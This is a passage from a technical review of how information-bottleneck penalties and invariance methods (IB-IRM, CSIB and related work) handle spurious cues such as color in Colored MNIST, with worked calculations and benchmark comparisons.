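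Each of the 27 alterations applies to the whole question set, whatever the correct answers are, so none involves a cue that predicts the answer. Typing errors and brightness are therefore nuisances in Achille and Soatto's sense. The unusual questions may well break associations that the model learned in training, but Oh and colleagues did not identify any such association or measure whether the model stopped using it.

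The object-presence test comes closest to testing for a spurious cue. A model can learn to answer from the wording of a question without properly checking the image, and Oh and colleagues speculate that the bottleneck discourages this. But their alterations degrade the images without changing how the wording relates to the answer. A test for a spurious cue would have to reverse that relation, as Colored MNIST does with color and label.

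## The case that compression keeps the strongest or cheapest cue

In Colored MNIST, a digit's color predicts its label in training but mostly contradicts it in the test. The dataset is constructed simply enough that we can calculate what an ideal bottleneck would keep. The penalty removes whichever cue is weaker in training, which here is the digit's shape, so it does not remove the spurious color cue as hoped.

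### What the penalty removes in Colored MNIST

When the two training environments are pooled in equal shares, color matches the label in 85% of pictures and the digit matches it in 75%. The digit can be treated as one binary feature, above 4 or not, because nothing else about it is relevant to the label. A representation can keep both features, one of them, or neither. The figures below are calculated from the recipe, not taken from experiments. The test loss is the average surprisal of the true test label, in bits, for a decoder that fits the training data perfectly.

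| What $Z$ keeps | $I(X;Z)$, bits | $I(Z;Y)$, bits | Best choice when β is | Test accuracy | Test loss, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color and digit | 1.91 | 0.49 | below 0.11 | 10% | 1.99 |
| Color only | 1 | 0.39 | 0.11 to 0.39 | 10% | 2.49 |
| Digit only | 1 | 0.19 | never | 75% | 0.81 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | above 0.39 | 50% | 1.00 |

Each threshold is the amount of label information gained per bit of storage. Adding the digit to a code that already holds the color takes 0.91 bits of storage and adds 0.098 bits of information about the label, a ratio of 0.108, so the objective favors adding it only when $\beta$ is below 0.108. Color alone provides 0.39 bits about the label for one bit of storage, so the code keeps it until $\beta$ reaches 0.39. The digit alone takes as much storage as the color alone and predicts the label less well, so no value of $\beta$ makes it the best choice.

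Even a representation that keeps both color and digit gets only 10% of the test pictures right. When the two disagree in training, the label matches the color 65% of the time, so the color always indicates the more probable label. The digit affects only the decoder's confidence. Dropping the digit makes the test loss worse, and a stronger penalty then improves the loss only by removing all information about the picture.

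An encoder can also keep only part of the information in a feature. For example, it can give the same code to all the pictures in which color and digit disagree, and for $\beta$ between about 0.07 and 0.13 this scores better than any row of the table. The decoder then has to guess on those pictures, and test accuracy is 42.5%, still below chance. Noisy codes would shift the thresholds again.

None of these refinements can isolate the digit, though. The formula that Tishby and colleagues derived for the optimal encoder arranges inputs by their label probabilities. Among pictures of high digits, the probability of label 1 is 94% with one color and 35% with the other. The formula does not allow a digit-only code, because such a code would have to treat those two groups alike but treat differently the low digits whose probability of label 1, 65%, lies between theirs.

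Ahuja and colleagues trained a network with their entropy penalty on this dataset, without any invariance constraint. Its test accuracy was 50.2%, against 16.8% for ERM, but a network that ignores the picture also gets 50%. The penalty most likely pushed the network toward the bottom row of the table, although accuracy alone cannot rule out some mixture of the two cues.

*Freeze then Train* (2022) analyzes a regression problem in which the intended feature and the spurious cue are both noisily related to the label. Roughly, plain training by empirical risk minimization is guaranteed to learn usable intended features only when the intended feature's relation to the label is less noisy than the cue's. In Colored MNIST, the intended feature's relation is noisier, with 25% errors for the digit and 15% for the color.

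### When the intended signal takes more bits

Compression can also favor a cue because it takes fewer bits to store. Ahuja and colleagues give an example in which the label starts as the exclusive-or (XOR) of two intended bits, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Random noise then flips the label with probability $q$. A single spurious bit copies the final label, but in training the copy is flipped with a probability below $q$. The intended bits are independent fair coins, so storing them takes two bits, while the spurious bit takes one and predicts the label better in training. They conclude that the information bottleneck "would bar" the intended pair.

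With flip probabilities of 25% and 15%, as in Colored MNIST, adding the intended pair to the cue still provides 0.098 bits about the label, but it now increases the penalized information by 1.91 bits instead of 0.91. The penalty weight at which the pair drops out therefore falls from 0.11 to about 0.05.

However, an encoder that computes the XOR needs to store only the one-bit result, not the pair, and the numbers are then exactly those of Colored MNIST. The encoder still keeps the cue, but only because the cue predicts the training label better. The extra bit is needed only by encoders that have to copy the two bits as they are.

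*Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) separates a cue's entropy from its strength more cleanly. In its two counterexamples, the intended signal is fully informative and the spurious cue is equally accurate in training, so the two differ only in entropy.

In one of them, the intended feature is a number, and the label depends on whether it is positive. In the first training environment, the cue is always −2 and the intended feature is −3 or −1. In the second, the cue is always 2 and the intended feature is 1 or 3. Because the cue is constant within each environment, a representation that copies it has zero entropy there, compared with one bit for a representation that copies the intended feature. In deployment, the cue is always 1 and the intended feature is −1 or 3, so a classifier that follows the cue always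 gives the same answer and is wrong half the time. The setup is rather artificial because, apart from label noise, each training environment contains only one class.

The other counterexample does not have that problem. The intended feature takes the values −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4 with equal probability in every environment, and its sign determines the label. The cue has the same sign as the feature, with values of −1 and 1 in one training environment and −0.5 and 0.5 in the other.

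| Feature in $Z$ | Training error | Entropy in each environment, bits | Error after the cue reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended, six values | 0 | 2.58 | 0 |
| Cue, two values | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The lowest-entropy predictor with no training error uses only the cue, and it misclassifies every example in deployment. Pooling the environments does not change the ranking, because the cue then takes four values and needs two bits, which is still less than 2.58 bits. IRM's invariance constraint does not help either, because the sign of the cue is already an optimal classifier in both environments.

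This result is compatible with the guarantee that Ahuja and colleagues proved, because in their setting the cue has the surplus variation. In Deng and Jia's examples, the intended feature has the surplus variation, so the same mechanism removes that feature and keeps the cue.

Both examples depend on a linear representation. A linear map can copy or rescale the six-valued feature, but only a nonlinear encoder can reduce it to its sign, which takes one bit. In training, that sign matches the sign of the cue on every example, so the penalty is the same whichever one the encoder keeps. This is the tie from the two-feature example at $p = 1$, and it is the more relevant case for deep networks. Deng and Jia have therefore shown that the bottleneck can favor the proxy when the encoder is restricted, but in their examples it favors neither feature when the encoder is flexible. They go on to propose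 adding counterfactual supervision.

### Bits carried and difficulty of computation

$I(X;Z)$ measures how much information about the input the encoder passes on, not how much processing it takes to extract it. Recognizing a cow from any angle takes many layers of processing and detecting green takes almost none, but the answer to either question fits in one bit. The penalty can therefore be the same for both features, even though one is much harder to extract. A representation can be compressed without being simple to compute, and vice versa.

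Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, study a kind of compression that does charge for the work. Imagine sending the labels of $N$ photographs to someone who already has the photographs. One first describes a rule for predicting the labels, and then sends whatever extra information the rule leaves unsettled. The minimum description length principle recommends the rule that makes the total message shortest. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every rule, the expected length for a rule $p$ is

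$$L(p) + N\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p^*(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and $p^*$ is the true distribution of labels. The first term is a fixed cost, while the second grows with the amount of data.

For the cows and camels, suppose for illustration that a rule about shape takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a rule about landscape. If the landscape matches the species in 90% of photographs, using the landscape rule adds 0.469 bits per photograph, so the shape rule gives the shorter message only after about 21,300 photographs. If the landscape matches the species in 99% of photographs, that number rises to about 124,000.

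On the same data, by contrast, an ideal bottleneck keeps shape rather than landscape at any sample size large enough to reveal the true probabilities, because both take one bit and shape predicts better. Two reasonable measures of compression can therefore favor opposite cues, so evidence that "compression" leads a network to a shortcut may concern description length rather than $I(X;Z)$.

Marty and colleagues also describe the opposite danger. Some spurious cues are complicated, such as subtle marks that reveal which environment a photograph came from. With little data, encoding these marks adds more to the description length than it saves, so the learner keeps to the intended signal. With enough data, it learns the marks too and becomes fragile. The intended signal is therefore the best choice only when the sample is large enough to rule out simple shortcuts but too small to justify encoding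 the complicated cues.

In the original Colored MNIST, color predicts the training label better than the digit does, so if color also takes no more bits to describe, a rule based only on the digit is not the shortest at any $N$. To test the theory, Marty and colleagues altered the dataset so that they could set the reliability of each feature separately, and added watermarks from a bank of arbitrary patterns. A larger bank gives the network more patterns to memorize. They report that trained networks switched from one feature to another in the order the theory predicts. The benchmark is semi-synthetic, and the theory treats a network as an ideal compressor, so how well the theory fits ordinary photographs is an open question.

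### What breaks the tie in training

If the penalty is the same for two cues, the training procedure determines which one the network keeps. Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss on small batches of examples. SGD tends to find simple rules, which researchers call simplicity bias.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured the simplicity of a feature in artificial data by the smallest number of straight pieces in a decision boundary that classifies as well as possible with that feature alone. If all the positive examples lie to the right of zero and all the negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. If positive and negative examples alternate in five slabs along a line, the boundary needs four.

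Shah and colleagues also built pictures with an MNIST digit above a photograph of a vehicle. One class paired the digit zero with automobiles and the other paired the digit one with trucks, so either half was enough to identify the class. To find out which half a trained network used, they shuffled one half across the test pictures, which broke its link to the label. Shuffling the digits reduced a standard measure of how well the network separates the classes from 1.0 to 0.5, the value for guessing. Shuffling the vehicles left it at 1.0, which showed that the networks had ignored them.

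In another dataset, the networks still relied exclusively on the simple feature, even though noise limited the best linear rule on it to 95% accuracy and each of the complex features could give 100%. An ideal bottleneck with a small penalty would have kept a complex feature, so this is a failure to find the optimum of the objective. This differs from the problem in Colored MNIST, where the optimum itself is bad.

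How easily a feature can be extracted seems to matter from the first step of training. According to the summary by Shah and colleagues, *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that training makes a network rely more on relevant features that can already be partly decoded from the untrained network. Both works used stylized data, in which features are easy to define. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out this limitation and rigorously define simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

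Two results from 2026 explain more of the mechanism. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study inputs of $d$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the XOR of the first two values, with no noise. The third value agrees with the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples, and the remaining values are irrelevant. A linear rule can use the third value but cannot compute the XOR.

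LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a network with one hidden layer learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. As the network becomes confident on the examples that the shortcut gets right, those examples contribute less to the gradient, and learning slows before the XOR signal has grown. After the network has seen as much data as it would need to learn the XOR if there were no shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on examples where it is wrong, as $d$ grows.

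The proof requires $\lambda$ to shrink faster than $1/\log d$, so exceptions to the shortcut become vanishingly rare as $d$ grows. For a constant $\lambda$, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the XOR but also keeps the shortcut. In their illustration of the early phases, $\lambda = 0.1$, so the XOR carries one bit about the label and the shortcut carries 0.53, the same amounts as shape and landscape. The ideal bottleneck therefore favors the XOR for every $\beta$ between 0 and 1, but SGD starts by learning the shortcut.

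Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain the difference in speed with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how training on one example changes a network's output on another. The kernel splits into independent patterns called eigenfunctions, each with its own eigenvalue. For a very wide network with squared-error loss, the remaining error along a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is proportional to $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is time. If the shortcut's eigenvalue is ten times the intended feature's, 63% of the error along the intended feature remains when 1% remains along the shortcut.

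Lim and colleagues prove for linear networks that patterns aligned with large clusters of training examples have large eigenvalues. A shortcut shared by most of the examples produces such a cluster. Waiting longer does not fully solve the problem, because the shortcut also receives more weight in the final solution. If the cluster centers are perpendicular and all at distance 1 from the origin, and each cluster has variance $\sigma^2$, then a cluster with a share $\pi$ of the data gets a weight of size

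$$\frac{\pi}{\sigma^2+\pi}.$$

With shares of 90% and 10% and a variance of 1, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are almost equal, at 0.99 and 0.91. The shortcut's lasting advantage therefore depends on both the sizes of the clusters and the spread within them.

These theorems cover linear networks. Lim and colleagues extend them by experiment to a small nonlinear network and to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on datasets such as Waterbirds, where 95% of the training pictures of water birds have a water background. They report that the shortcuts in real images predicted the labels less well than the intended features but aligned better with the top eigenfunctions. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) has a related measure of a cue's simplicity for regression, the largest eigenvalue of the cue's covariance.

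A penalty therefore tends to act on a network that has already learned the shortcut well. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that easier spurious features slow the learning of intended ones, and that networks retain the spurious features even after learning the intended ones well. An ideal bottleneck would discard the spurious features once they no longer helped predict the label. Whether training reaches that point depends on how soon the network learns the intended features.

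Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, connect shortcut learning to $I(X;Z)$, the quantity that the bottleneck penalizes. They trained networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits after adding a small white patch to a corner of every even training digit. An upper bound on $I(X;Z)$ rose, then fell sharply as the network came to rely on the patch. From then on, the error on images without patches grew. When only some of the even digits had the patch, the bound settled at a higher value, though this value was lower when the patch was more reliable.

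In principle, parity needs one bit whether it comes from the digit's shape or from a patch. In these networks, though, using the patch took fewer bits, presumably because different handwritten eights leave different traces in the representation and identical patches do not. An imperfect encoder can therefore spend more bits on a cue that is harder to extract, and the penalty would then favor the shortcut instead of being neutral. However, Adnan and colleagues did not train with a penalty, and their estimate applies only to infinitely wide networks. They intended the fall in $I(X;Z)$ as a warning sign that a network has come to rely on a shortcut. A bottleneck lowers $I(X;Z)$ by design, so the fall can no longer serve as that warning.

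### Trained bottlenecks compared with the ideal

Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, compared the exact bottleneck objective with trained VIB models on Colored MNIST. To optimize the exact objective, they replaced each picture with its color and digit, which together contain everything in the picture that matters for the label. They then trained VIB networks on the actual pictures and slowly raised the penalty weight. For both versions, they tracked how training and test losses changed as the penalty grew.

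The two paths differed. Federici and colleagues explain that the objective does not specify what a network should discard, so whether it loses color, digit or handwriting style depends on the biases of its architecture. That fits the work on simplicity bias, but they did not test it by swapping architectures. Their main comparison uses the same encoder and classifier architecture for every method, so it shows that the paths differ without testing whether architecture is the reason.

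Most of the other methods in the comparison followed their ideal paths closely on this dataset. Those methods use the environment labels, whereas the bottleneck "blindly discards" features, as Federici and colleagues put it. Even if a designer calculates that a given $\beta$ should remove a cue, a trained VIB may not remove it.

Their theory also explains why a bottleneck can look promising at first. When the relation between input and label changes after training, a model that fits the training distribution perfectly must make errors at test time. Removing those errors requires discarding some information that predicts the training label, but discarding the wrong information makes the relation between the representation and the label less stable. In Colored MNIST, discarding the color leaves a feature that works equally well in training and test, while discarding the digit raises the test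 loss from 1.99 to 2.49 bits.

### The reply from human labels

Defenders of the bottleneck can object that Colored MNIST is unusual because its digit is only partially informative about the label. If Ahuja and colleagues are right that the intended signal is usually fully informative about human labels, then the background is normally the weaker cue, and a bottleneck that removes the weaker cue does what the designer wants.

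A hypothetical version of the cow and camel example can test how much this reply depends on careful labeling. The landscape matches the species in 90% of photographs, and hurried labelers go by the landscape in some fraction of cases. The model still has access to the animal's shape. The values below are calculated from these assumptions.

| Labels based on landscape | Shape matches label | Landscape matches label | β above which shape alone beats keeping both |
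|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 0 |
| 1% | 99.9% | 90.1% | 0.007 |
| 10% | 99% | 91% | 0.07 |
| 50% | 95% | 95% | 0.40 |

The reply holds up fairly well here. Shape remains the stronger cue until labelers rely on the landscape half the time. With a tenth of the labels affected, the ideal bottleneck still keeps the shape and drops the landscape across a wide range of penalty weights, from 0.07 to 0.92. But a very small penalty is no longer enough. At $10^{-3}$, which worked well for Alemi and colleagues on MNIST, the ideal bottleneck would keep the landscape even if labelers had used it for only 1% of the photographs.

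The designer rarely knows which row applies. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they classified COCO and Terra Incognita as fully informative by assuming that the labelers did not need the background. That assumption is plausible for a clear picture of a cow, but wildlife cameras also take blurred pictures at night, and a labeler who knows which species live at a location could reasonably use that knowledge.

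Careful labels also do not make the intended signal easy to learn. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's problem, the intended signal is an XOR that determines every label without error, yet SGD still learns the shortcut first. The complex features that Shah and colleagues' networks ignored were also perfectly predictive. A bottleneck can help in such cases only if its penalty changes which feature the network learns. Ahuja and colleagues proved a speed-up, but both features in their example are equally easy to use, so the result does not show whether the penalty can do this.

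## The case that compression needs help to identify the spurious cue

On the intermediate view, compression has a smaller role because a bottleneck alone cannot identify which associations will last. Another source of information, such as a comparison between environments or a person's answers about altered examples, must first rule out the misleading cues that predict the label well. The penalty then removes any remaining features that add nothing to the prediction.

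### What no training set can settle

Outside information about the cue does not settle what the limits are. Ahuja and colleagues establish one with an impossibility theorem (their Theorem 2), which relies on the support of a feature, roughly the set of values the feature can take. Support overlap means that every value that occurs in deployment also occurs in some training environment, though perhaps much more or less often.

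The theorem uses the same linear model as the guarantee for fully informative signals, with random label flips at rate $q$. If the intended features are bounded and separable in training but can take new values in deployment, then every deterministic learning algorithm fails in some possible environment, where its classifier's error exceeds $q$.

For example, suppose two measurements, $z_1$ and $z_2$, describe an animal's shape, and the animal is a cow if $z_1$ is positive and a camel otherwise. In training, $z_1$ lies between 1 and 2 for cows and between −2 and −1 for camels, while $z_2$ lies between −1 and 1 for both. The rule "cow if $z_1 + 0.5z_2 \ge 0$" classifies every training animal correctly, but it misclassifies a new cow with $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = -4$ as a camel. The rule doesn't use the background, which is the spurious cue, so removing that cue would not prevent the error.

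Linear regression does not have this problem because numerical labels show how steeply the outcome changes with each feature, and the same slope applies outside the training range. In classification, the labels show only which side of the boundary each example is on.

Deng and Jia point out that full support overlap is a stronger condition than necessary. An animal with $z_1 = 3$ and $z_2 = 2$ lies outside the training range, yet every linear rule that separates the training animals classifies it correctly. They therefore require only that any classifier of the intended features that is optimal in training stays optimal in deployment. Both conditions are assumptions about deployment that the training data cannot confirm.

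### Combining the bottleneck with invariance

IB-IRM, the method that Ahuja and colleagues propose, adds a bottleneck to invariant risk minimization. In its exact form, it considers only predictors whose average training loss is below a chosen threshold and whose classifier is optimal in every training environment. Among these, it picks the one whose output has the lowest entropy. The trainable version turns the two constraints and the entropy into a weighted sum:

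$$\sum_e \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)\Big).$$

The first term is the prediction loss in environment $e$, the second is the IRMv1 penalty, and the third is the bottleneck, again with variance in place of entropy. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives IB-ERM, and setting $\beta$ to zero gives IRMv1, the trainable form of IRM.

Ahuja and colleagues describe a problem that requires both penalties, in which one cue is a noisy copy of the intended feature and another is a noisy copy of the final label. In Colored MNIST, color is already a cue of the second kind. To add the first kind, suppose each picture has a light or dark border that matches the digit's class (above 4 or not) 90% of the time in both training environments. The figures below are derived from this setup.

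| What $Z$ keeps | $I(X;Z)$, bits | $I(Z;Y)$, bits | Same relation to the label in both environments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 1 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Border | 1 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Digit and border | 1.47 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Color | 1 | 0.39 | No |
| Digit and color | 1.91 | 0.49 | No |

The invariance constraint excludes the last two rows. The color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so no single classifier that outputs probabilities based on the color is optimal in both. Compression is needed to exclude the border, because its relation to the label is the same in both environments and so satisfies the constraint. The border takes up storage but adds no information about the label beyond what the digit provides. Of the three representations that satisfy the constraint, the digit alone scores highest, and it also beats an empty representation when $\beta$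 is below 0.19. Without the constraint, the bottleneck would keep the color.

Under zero-one loss, the constraint would not exclude the color either. That loss depends only on which label is more probable, and following the color is the best rule in both environments.

The partially informative half of Theorem 4 gives a guarantee for regression. The label is a linear function of the intended features plus noise, and the spurious features are correlated with that noise in at least one training environment. ERM and IB-ERM fail because the spurious features help predict the part of the label that the intended features miss, so using them lowers training error. IRM and IB-IRM both succeed if there are more than $2d$ sufficiently varied training environments, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For a model with 100 inputs, the guarantee requires more than 200 environments, while most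 of the experiments have two or three.

The bottleneck is unnecessary for this half of the theorem, since IRM succeeds without it, but it does no harm. Designers seldom know whether their signal is fully or partially informative, so Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM, the only one of the four methods with a guarantee in both cases. They also extend the two-cue example to a wider class of linear classification problems, in which only IB-IRM has a guarantee.

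### Where IB-IRM helped

The experiments support the combination less clearly than the theorems do. The first four rows below give accuracy, and the last three give error rates on the linear unit tests.

| Task | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| CS-CMNIST | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
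| COCO | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |
| Example 2, six environments | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Example 3, three environments | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Example 3, six environments | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

On each of the two MNIST tasks, IB-IRM matches the better of its two penalties used alone. On Colored MNIST, it beats IRM by 0.7 points, with standard deviations of about 1.7, so adding the bottleneck made no detectable difference there.

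Adding the invariance penalty to the bottleneck made the result on COCO 6.6 points worse, and on Example 2 with six environments it eliminated the bottleneck's entire gain over ERM. IB-IRM includes IB-ERM as a special case, so these losses come from the choice of weights, not the form of the objective. Ahuja and colleagues set both weights to 1 for COCO and suggest that better tuning would fix that result.

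Example 3 is a partially informative problem. The intended features shift slightly with the label, in the same direction in every environment, while the spurious features shift much more, in a direction drawn at random for each environment. With three environments and at least three spurious features, some linear rule on the spurious features will usually work equally well in all three environments. That may be why all four methods did little better than guessing, although an oracle had an error of only 0.01. With six environments both invariance methods improved, but they can't be ranked because the standard deviations were about 0.19.

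The Colored MNIST scores also depend on information from outside the training objective. Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty weights using 2,500 labeled pictures from the test distribution, in which the color usually contradicts the label. They note that Arjovsky and colleagues had tuned IRM in a similar way. When they chose the weights on data that resembled the training set instead, accuracy fell to 16.5% for IRM and 18.4% for IB-IRM, about the same as for ERM. This is to be expected, because a network that follows the color gets 85% of such data right, while one that follows the digit gets 75%. In practice, then, the two training environments were not enough to identify the color as spurious, and much of the improvement depended on the pictures with reversed colors.

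### Measuring instability in bits

The IRMv1 penalty is an approximation that assumes a linear classifier on top of the representation. Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, replace it with a mutual information term. Writing $D$ for the environment, they maximize

$$I(Z;Y) - \lambda\, I(Y;D\mid Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z).$$

The middle term measures how much information the environment adds about the label once $Z$ is known. It is zero when $Z$ has the same relation to the label in every environment. To estimate it, Li and colleagues train two classifiers, one on $Z$ alone and one on both $Z$ and the environment label. If the second has a lower loss, the relation between $Z$ and the label changes with the environment, and the encoder is trained to close the gap. The last term is the usual VIB penalty.

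The method assumes that a spurious feature depends on both the label and the environment, so its relation to the label changes between environments. But some spurious cues appear stable in every training environment, especially when there are few environments. Li and colleagues call these cues pseudo-invariant and rely on the compression term to remove them. They consider a classifier that can use only one feature, and take for granted that the intended feature gives the lowest training error of all the stable ones. The argument for compression alone also needed this premise about accuracy.

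In Colored MNIST, the middle term is small for the color. Knowing the environment adds only 0.014 bits about the label to what the color reveals, because the color matches the label at similar rates in the two training environments (80% and 90%). The color carries 0.20 bits more about the label than the digit does. Among the digit, the color and the two together, the digit scores best on the ideal objective when $\lambda$ is above about 24. Adding compression with $\beta = 0.1$ lowers that threshold to about 17, so compression helps here, but only when $\lambda$ is already large.

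Li and colleagues report 74.2% accuracy on CS-CMNIST, against 71.8% for IB-IRM, but the standard deviation of their result is 4.8 points. They also report only 11.2% for ERM on this task, where Ahuja and colleagues measured 60.3%, so the two setups must have differed. In a second test, they drew colored lines on small photographs from ten classes. The lines matched the class half the time in training and were absent from the test. The full method reached 71.0%, compared with 69.7% for IB-ERM, 65.6% for ERM and 42.7% for IRM. IB-ERM, which has no invariance penalty, therefore achieved most of the full method's gain over ERM.

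The published ablations do not establish what each penalty adds. With one penalty switched off, the same two test scores, 69.52% and 66.93%, are reported for both tasks, which looks like a copying error.

On DomainBed, a suite of image datasets for testing models in unfamiliar conditions, the method averaged 64.9% accuracy over seven datasets, compared with 63.2% for ERM and 64.0% for the best of the other methods. On the suite's version of Colored MNIST, it reached 39.9%, below IRM's 40.3%.

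### Penalizing what the label does not explain

Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features*, keep the IRM penalty but change the measure of compression. They penalize $H(Z\mid Y)$, the uncertainty about the representation that remains once one knows the label. For a deterministic encoder,

$$H(Z\mid Y) = H(Z) - I(Z;Y),$$

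so the penalty gives compression and prediction equal weight.

Their theorem starts from a representation $Z = aZ_{\text{inv}} + bZ_{\text{spu}}$ that mixes the intended feature with a spurious one. It assumes that the two features are independent once one knows the label, and it scales each of them and the mixture to have variance 1 given the label. The scaling makes $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. A standard inequality for the entropy of a sum then gives

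$$H(Z\mid Y) \;\ge\; H(Z_{\text{inv}}\mid Y) + b^2\big[H(Z_{\text{spu}}\mid Y) - H(Z_{\text{inv}}\mid Y)\big].$$

If the bracket is positive, any use of the spurious feature raises $H(Z\mid Y)$ above its minimum, so limiting it to that minimum forces $b$ to zero. A designer would have to know the entropy of the intended feature in advance to set the limit exactly.

Which feature the penalty favors depends on the sign of the bracket. Nguyen and colleagues assume that it is positive, meaning that within each class the intended feature varies less than the spurious one. If the reverse is true, then by the same argument with the two features swapped, the penalty favors the spurious cue. The designer therefore has to supply, in effect, the knowledge that the cue is the noisier feature.

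Their results fit this reading. In CS-CMNIST, the label is the digit itself, so knowing the label leaves no uncertainty about the digit but some about the color. The method reached 85.7% accuracy there, against 71.8% for IB-IRM. In Colored MNIST, knowing the label leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the digit's class but only 0.61 about the color. The assumption therefore fails, and the method's accuracy was 17.5%. The four competing methods also failed when Ahuja and colleagues tuned them only on data that resembled the training set, and Nguyen and colleagues tuned their method the same way.

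The 14-point gain is the largest any of these methods achieved on CS-CMNIST, but the comparison is not fully controlled. Nguyen and colleagues took the competing scores from Ahuja and colleagues instead of rerunning the methods, and the two papers list the widths of the network's layers in opposite order. On Example 3 with six environments, the method's accuracy was 84%, compared with 86% for IRM. On a scrambled version of the same task, the method's accuracy was 90% and IRM's was again 86%. All of these Example 3 results had standard deviations of 17 to 19 points.

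### Asking a person about altered examples

Deng and Jia use a different source of information. Their algorithm, counterfactual supervision-based information bottleneck (CSIB), has a person judge whether the features that a classifier relies on really affect the label. It applies to linear models and proceeds in rounds:

1. Train a classifier with IB-ERM.
2. Split the input space into the directions that the classifier's representation uses and those that it ignores. A standard matrix factorization, singular value decomposition, does this.
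3. Take one training example and make two altered copies. In one copy, set all the used directions to a large negative value, and in the other to a large positive value. Leave the ignored directions alone.
4. Have a person label both copies.
5. If the two labels are the same, the used directions do not affect the true label. Delete them from every input and return to the first step. If the labels differ, stop and keep the classifier.

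Suppose the first classifier tells cows from camels by landscape. The person sees the same cow against a very green background and then a very beige one and answers "cow" both times. The algorithm removes the landscape and trains again. The next classifier has to use the animal's shape. The altered copies now look like two different species, so the algorithm stops.

Because the person supplies combinations that the training data may lack, such as a cow in a desert, the algorithm works with a single environment and does not require the cue to vary on its own. The bottleneck is still important because a low-entropy classifier is less likely to use two features where one is enough. If the first classifier used both shape and landscape, the two copies would differ in both, the person would give them different labels, and the algorithm would stop without removing the landscape.

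Deng and Jia prove that the algorithm succeeds for three linear models of the relationship between the cue and the intended signal, including the models behind their counterexamples to IB-IRM. They assume only their weaker condition on deployment, not support overlap. Their synthetic tests, which here use a single training environment, show where the questions make a difference. The figures are error rates.

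| Intended features, compared with the cue | ERM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | CSIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower entropy, much smaller margin | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Higher entropy, similar margin | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Higher entropy, much larger margin | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The margin is the gap between the two classes, and ordinary training tends to favor features with a large margin. In the first row, the bottleneck already selects the intended features, so the person's answers change nothing. In the other two rows, it selects the spurious cue, and IB-ERM does no better than guessing until the answers correct the selection. The results are less stable when a random rotation mixes the features. On the rotated version of the last task, CSIB had an error of 0.21, compared with only 0.09 for IRM. Deng and Jia attribute the instability to using variance in place of entropy.

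On Colored MNIST, CSIB reached 60.0%, compared with 43.8% for IB-IRM, 20.4% for IRM and 9.9% for ERM. This is well short of the 75% that a classifier would get if it read every digit correctly. Deng and Jia's theorem does not apply here because the digit is only partially informative about the label, but a person can still see that recoloring a digit doesn't change which digit it is. Deng and Jia also used 20 test samples to choose the settings for all their methods, so this experiment again used some information about the shift.

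The third step is the hard one for ordinary photographs, because pushing a linear direction in pixel space to an extreme value rarely produces a picture that anyone could label. Deng and Jia suggest first learning a representation that linearly separates causal and spurious features, but that problem is still unsolved in general.

### Cues that never fail in training

Comparing environments reveals a spurious cue only if the cue's relation to the label differs between them. Deng and Jia prove a theorem based on this objection. Suppose a single linear boundary on the spurious features separates the two classes across all the training environments combined, and the spurious features have lower entropy than the intended ones in each environment. Then the invariance constraint does not help, as in their two counterexamples, and ERM, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM all fail, whatever the training-loss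 threshold.

Such a boundary becomes likely when there are many spurious features. In one of their models, Deng and Jia find that it probably exists if there are fewer than half as many environments as spurious features. A photograph has thousands of background pixels, while a typical benchmark has a handful of environments. They respond by asking the counterfactual question, which does not require the cue to have failed in training.

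### Missing environment labels

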